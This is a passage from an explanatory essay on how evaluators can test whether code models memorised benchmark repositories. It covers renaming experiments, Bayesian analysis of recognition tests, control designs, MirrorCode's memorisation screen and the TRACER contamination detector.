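For Claim 3, the tasks that models still solved after renaming matter more than those they no longer solved. GPT-5.4-mini solved 35.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with all four changes in place. Some of these successes may have depended on memory that renaming failed to block, but the experiment cannot show how many. Chen and colleagues did not ask the models to name the renamed projects, so they could not compare success rates on projects the models recognised with those on projects they didn't.

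The controlled training by Bisharat and colleagues is clearer evidence, because they knew which copy of a model had trained on which task. Both models kept a little more than half the benefit of training when the tasks were renamed. Qwen's remaining benefit was 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 7.8), which is unlikely to be chance. Gemma solved 17.1% of the renamed tasks it had trained on and 12.7% of those it hadn't, a benefit of 4.4 points, compared with 8.0 points before renaming.

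The training examples paired a description with a specification and did not name the source repository. The models therefore benefited from memorised material without any training that connected it to its source, which contradicts Claim 3 as a general rule.

It is less certain how often this happens with ordinary contamination, because models often train on a public repository's files alone, without descriptions that could later prompt their memory. Bisharat and colleagues also trained another pair of Qwen models on the test specifications without their descriptions. The benefit was then only 2.7 points with the original names and close to zero with new ones, and neither was clearly different from zero. Yet for 106 of 110 tasks, the copy trained on a file gave its text a higher probability than the other copy did. The models retained something from the files, but the experiment was too small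 to show whether it helped them solve the tasks.

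## What a failed recognition test proves

Suppose a model reads code from Django with its identifiers removed and cannot name the project. How much this should lower an evaluator's suspicion that the model memorised Django depends on how strong the suspicion was before the test, and on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of memorised projects that the model names, and specificity is the share of projects not memorised that it does not name.

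### The same failure in a weak test and a strong one

Bayes' theorem combines these numbers. If p is the probability of memorisation before the test, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then:

P(memorised | not named) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

The numerator is the share of all projects that the model memorised but failed to name. The denominator is that share plus the share that it neither memorised nor named.

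The table compares a test with 30% sensitivity to one with 95%. Both tests have 98% specificity and are applied to 1,000 projects. The prior probability that the model has memorised a project is 80%, so it has memorised 800 of them. All these inputs are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Sensitivity 30% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised and named | 240 | 760 |
| Memorised but not named | 560 | 40 |
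| Not memorised but named | 4 | 4 |
| Neither memorised nor named | 196 | 196 |
| Share of unnamed projects that the model memorised | 74% | 17% |

A failure in the weak test lowers the probability of memorisation only from 80% to 74%, while a failure in the strong test lowers it to 17%. With this prior and specificity, a test needs a sensitivity of about 76% for a failure to lower the probability to 50%, and about 97% to lower it to 10%.

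Specificity has little effect on the probability of memorisation after a negative result. If specificity were 80% instead of 98%, the two probabilities would be 78% and 20%. It matters more when the model names the project. In the weak test, a correct name raises the probability of memorisation to 98% if specificity is 98%, but only to 86% if it is 80%.

A low prior can make a poor test look good. For an obscure project with a prior of 20%, a failure in the weak test leaves a probability of 15%. That probability is low mainly because the prior was low, since the test reduced it by only five percentage points.

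### Positive controls

To measure the test's sensitivity, an evaluator needs positive controls, which are projects that the model has certainly memorised. The evaluator removes their identifiers with the same tool used on the target project, asks the model the same question about each one, and counts how many it names.

Models with open training data, such as OLMo, are the obvious source of controls. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on two million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 45,267 repositories. An evaluator could draw controls from those repositories after checking that the training text included their names. The average pull request changed only 1.7 files, so the controls should be files that the model saw in training.

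If the evaluator counts every project in the training data as memorised, however, the measured sensitivity will be too low, because some of the misses will be projects of which the model retained nothing. To remove these, the evaluator can show the model the first part of an original file, names included, and keep the project as a control only if the model continues the file with long, distinctive passages of the real text. But this check selects the projects the model has memorised best, and the test will probably catch fewer of those it has memorised less well, so the measured sensitivity is then likely to be too high.

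Controls for commercial models have the same fault. The fixes that OpenAI got three such models to reproduce could serve as controls, but they are the cases where a tester has already managed to elicit memorised content.

An evaluator can instead create the memory by training one copy of an open model on a repository it cannot have seen, together with the repository's name. The evaluator leaves a second copy unchanged, then asks both to name the repository from its stripped code. Varying the number of training passes shows how much exposure the model needs before it can answer. This need not take a prohibitive amount of computation. Zhu and colleagues trained on the Python part of their collection in about 60 hours with 32 processors, and a single repository is far smaller.

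A copy trained heavily on one repository may give that repository's name whatever code it is given. If it gives that name for 25 of 30 stripped files from the repository, but also for 20 of 30 files from elsewhere, most of its correct answers are little evidence that it recognised the code. The evaluator therefore has to test the trained copy on unrelated code too.

A test's sensitivity measured on one model or one kind of project may not hold for another. *Learned or Memorized* (Djiré, 2026) found that the risk of memorisation in code models depended heavily on the task and the model. A project's fame probably matters too, so a model's success with Django is weak evidence of how it would do with a small library. The controls should resemble the target in fame, age, programming language and sample length.

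### Negative controls

Repositories created after the model's training can serve as negative controls, because the model cannot have memorised them, apart from any older code they contain.

When the test files come from projects that did not exist when the model was trained, a better measure than counting correct names is how often the model gives the name of the target. If the target is Django, the evaluator shows the model stripped files from recent, independent web frameworks and counts the answers of "Django". A model that gives this answer for 12 of 40 such files is guessing from what the code does, and it may be doing the same when it answers "Django" for real Django code. Counting correct names is not much use because the model can hardly guess the names of such new projects, so the specificity would be near 100% even if it guessed wildly. If it does get a name right, the removal tool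 has probably missed a string containing it.

The wording of the question has to stay the same for both sets of controls and for the target. Telling a model to guess when unsure will probably raise sensitivity and lower specificity, while telling it to answer only when certain will do the reverse. An evaluator who measured specificity with a cautious prompt and sensitivity with a bold one would have figures from two different tests.

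### Zero correct answers in thirty

Suppose that a model names none of 30 stripped samples. If its true success rate is r and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is:

P(no successes in n trials) = (1 − r)ⁿ

If a model fails all 30 trials of a recognition test, the 95% upper bound on its recognition rate is 9.5%. At that rate, the probability of 30 failures is 5%. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3 divided by the number of trials, which gives 10%.

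| True success rate | Chance of no successes in 30 trials |
|---|---|
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

Thirty failures are therefore good evidence against a success rate of 20%, but not against one of 5%. The meaning of the bound depends on what the 30 samples were.

If the model failed to name any of 30 projects it had memorised, the test is nearly useless. Its sensitivity is probably below 10%, so with a prior of 80% and a specificity of 98%, a failure would leave the probability of memorisation at 79% or more. If the model was instead tested on 30 held-out repositories and never gave the target's name, the specificity is probably above 90%, but this doesn't establish the 98% used in the example. Supporting 98% with the same confidence would take 149 held-out trials without a false answer. Supporting a sensitivity of 95% would take 59 memorised projects, all correctly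 named.

If all 30 samples came from the target project, the 10% bound applies only to how often the model names that project from such samples, not to the probability that the model memorised it. A model that memorised every file but never learned to connect the files with the project's name would fail all 30 times.

This is also why an evaluator cannot assume that repeated failures are independent evidence. If ten tests with 30% sensitivity failed independently, the probability of memorisation would fall from 80% to about 12%. But if all ten failed because removing the identifiers deleted the only clue the model could use, the last nine add no evidence, and the probability stays at 74%, where it was after the first failure.

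### Looking for the cause of a false negative

A false negative here is a memorised project that the model fails to name. This can happen for several reasons, and a better test has to address the one that caused the failure.

| Why the model does not name the project | Design that can expose it |
|---|---|
| The removal deleted the clue it would have used | Removing cues in stages |
| It recognises the code but cannot produce the name | Choosing from a list |
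| Another answer, or a refusal, is more probable | Ranking candidates by probability |
| It gives the right name only occasionally | Repeated sampling |
| The question does not lead it through the necessary steps | A tester who adapts |

The evaluator removes cues in stages: first the project's name, then the comments, the other identifiers, the text strings and finally the names of outside libraries. After each stage, the evaluator starts a new conversation so the model cannot repeat an earlier answer. Suppose the model names 28 of 30 positive controls until the strings are removed, and only 4 of 30 afterwards. Failing to name the target is then strong evidence that the model does not recognise it if the failure occurs before the strings are removed, but almost no evidence if it occurs afterwards.

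A model that fails to name a project may still be able to pick it from a list, as a person can with a forgotten author's name. With 20 names to choose from and 30 samples from different projects, a model that guesses would get 1.5 right on average and five or more right less than 2% of the time, so even a modest score can indicate recognition. The other names should come from the same field, or the model could pick the only web framework on the list without recognising the project. The list also needs a "none of these" option, which should be the right answer for some samples.

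**Ranking candidates by probability.** Some models avoid committing themselves, as GPT-5 did when Barkhordar and Thapa asked whether it had written a program. An evaluator with access to a model's output probabilities can ignore the answer it gives and look at how probable each name was. Famous names have a head start, so the evaluator compares each name's probability after the stripped code with its probability after unrelated code. In this invented example, the code comes from Bottle, a small Python web framework:

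| Candidate | After the stripped code | After unrelated code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 3% | 2.5% | 1.2 |
| Flask | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Bottle | 0.4% | 0.02% | 20 |

The code has made the name "Bottle" 20 times more probable, although the model would still almost never give it as an answer. Tests on held-out repositories can show how often a ratio this high arises by chance. Comparing probabilities doesn't work with services that withhold them.

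Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model names the project in 5% of its answers, one attempt will probably miss it, but 30 attempts have a 79% chance of producing the name at least once. Repeated attempts also produce more false positives. If a model that had not memorised the project would still name it 2% of the time, 30 attempts would produce the name at least once in 45% of cases, and the specificity of the whole procedure would fall from 98% to 55%. Comparing how often the name comes up for the target and for the negative controls is safer than counting a single appearance as recognition.

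Horlboge and colleagues' classifiers recovered much of their accuracy after training on disguised code, which suggests that a single fixed question will understate what a model can do. A person or another model could instead question the model over several turns, as in OpenAI's probes, asking it to describe the code, restore some names, suggest a field, and then check each suggested project against the details. A tester that knows the answer may give it away, so the tester should see only the stripped code and should question the model about held-out repositories in the same way.

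In a stronger test, the evaluator fine-tunes the model to name projects from stripped code, using examples from many repositories, and then tries it on the target. The target must not appear among the examples. Otherwise, the model could learn the project's name from the labels, and a correct answer wouldn't show that it had memorised the project before fine-tuning.

None of these designs can detect a model that benefits from having memorised a project but cannot link the code to the project's name, as happened in the experiment by Bisharat and colleagues. Detecting this requires comparing the model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, whether or not it can name the projects.

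### MirrorCode and its memorisation screen

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which AI models rebuild programs without their source code, relies on a negative result of this general kind. Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, and it has 25 target programs. The model can run the original program with any arguments and see what it prints. It also receives documentation and sample tests, but has no internet access. The model solves a task only if its version produces exactly the right output on every test, including the roughly one third that the model never sees.

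These are demanding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt `gotree`, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions of `gotree` still failed one of the 2,001 tests, so they did not count as solving it. Opus 4.7 led at the launch in June with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Across all the models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, according to figures quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026). The hardest program was `ruff`, which checks and formats Python code.

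Epoch AI screened for memorisation because the models had probably seen the original programs in training. Its public description gives the screen's outcome, but not the questions or whether the screen removed any names. It refers readers to the technical paper for details.

During the benchmark, a model has the documentation and the program's own output, which may include help text and error messages. A screen that offers fewer clues, such as a recognition test on stripped code, could miss source code that the model would recall during the benchmark. A pass would be much stronger evidence that the model had not memorised the program if it had the program's name and documentation and still could not reproduce any of the source.

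As mentioned earlier, models rebuilt several programs that had passed the screen and failed to rebuild others that it had flagged. Epoch AI bases its argument on these two observations.

The successes are evidence that models can do this work without having memorised the program, but only if the screen would usually have caught a memorised one. Suppose a model solved five programs that had passed a screen as weak as the 30% test above. Each program would still have a 74% chance of being memorised, but if the five chances were independent, the probability that the model had memorised all five would be only 22%. A weak screen can therefore support the modest claim that at least one of the solved programs was not memorised, even though it cannot rule out memorisation for any particular one. This support is weaker if memorised programs are easier to solve, or if the screen missed all five for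 the same reason.

The failures show that memorisation was not enough for success, but they don't rule out that it helped. One wrong output among hundreds or thousands of tests counts as a failure, so a model might have memorised much of a program and still fail because it got one command wrong.

To find out whether memorisation helped, an evaluator needs the success rates of both groups. The table shows two invented sets of results. In each, the screen flags 12 of the 25 programs and models solve 17, the total Clark quotes.

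| | Flagged programs solved | Passed programs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation appears to help | 10 of 12 (83%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Memorisation does not appear to help | 7 of 12 (58%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |

Both sets fit Epoch AI's two observations equally well. Even complete figures would leave doubt, because with so few programs, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row about one time in eight. Program size could also distort the comparison. If the famous programs were also the largest, models might have memorised them best and still failed on them most often because of their size.

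Some features of the benchmark limit what a model can gain from memory. The model often has to write in a different language from the original, so it cannot just recite the source. It could still remember how the original divides the work or handles an unusual input. A reader commenting under *The Epoch Brief* raises a different objection, that many of the programs are collections of standard functions with plenty of examples in the training data. If so, a model could succeed through general knowledge without having memorised the program, and a memorisation screen should not flag that.

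Epoch AI accepts that contamination might have inflated the scores, but expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to code the models have never seen. MirrorCode's three private targets do not test this expectation directly. Keeping them private stops future models from training on the tasks, but a model may already have trained on the source code if those programs are also open source. A program written after the model's training, or one whose source has never been public, would be a better test.

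### Searching the training data instead

If the training data is available, an evaluator can search it for the test material without querying the model. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) presents a detector that compares the programming exercises in a benchmark with those in a post-training dataset, a collection of examples used to refine a model after its main training.

The same task can be described in very different words. One benchmark exercise gives a few lines of code and the task of checking whether every opening bracket has a matching closing one. A training exercise describes a "valid parentheses sequence" in a long paragraph. They share almost no phrasing, but the same solution works for both.

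TRACER works in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites every task description in a standard form.
2. A second model scores the similarity of each pair of tasks from 0 to 1. TRACER treats pairs at 0.9 or above as identical and discards those at 0.6 or below.
3. A language model sorts the remaining pairs into four groups: identical tasks, slight variants, different tasks with the same underlying method, and unrelated tasks.
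4. TRACER drops trivial exercises, such as adding up a list, because they appear everywhere.

Di and colleagues labelled 540 pairs by hand and compared TRACER with three earlier kinds of detector. In the table, recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of contaminated pairs that a detector finds, and precision is the share of the pairs it flags that are contaminated.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
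|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of text and programs | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| A language model asked for a yes or no | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| TRACER | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The yes-or-no detector raised no false alarms, but it missed five out of six contaminated pairs. An evaluator who relied on it would get many clean results, which would be weak evidence that the pairs were uncontaminated.

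The broad definition of contamination explains part of the gap. Of the 265 contaminated pairs, 128 shared only a method, and a model that applies a method learned from one problem to another is arguably showing general skill. But the definition cannot explain the whole gap. The other 137 pairs were identical tasks or slight variants. The yes-or-no detector's recall of 0.17 means it caught about 45 pairs, and even if all 45 were among these 137, it would have missed two thirds of them.

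TRACER's recall is probably overstated. Di and colleagues took their pairs only from those that the similarity model had already scored above 0.5, so the test may have left out the best-disguised matches. They also examined 59 pairs that TRACER had put in the wrong group. In about half of these, the language model had missed the method that the two tasks shared or had given too much weight to superficial details. In another 37%, it had confused neighbouring groups, such as slight variants and tasks with the same method.

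For a project like Django, a search of this kind could mainly improve the prior estimate of whether the model memorised the code, by showing whether the code was in its training data. TRACER would not be enough, because it compares descriptions of exercises rather than repository files, and repositories usually appear in a model's main training data. Finding a match would not show that the model retained the code. If a search of one post-training dataset found no match, the model could still have learned all of Django before that dataset was used.
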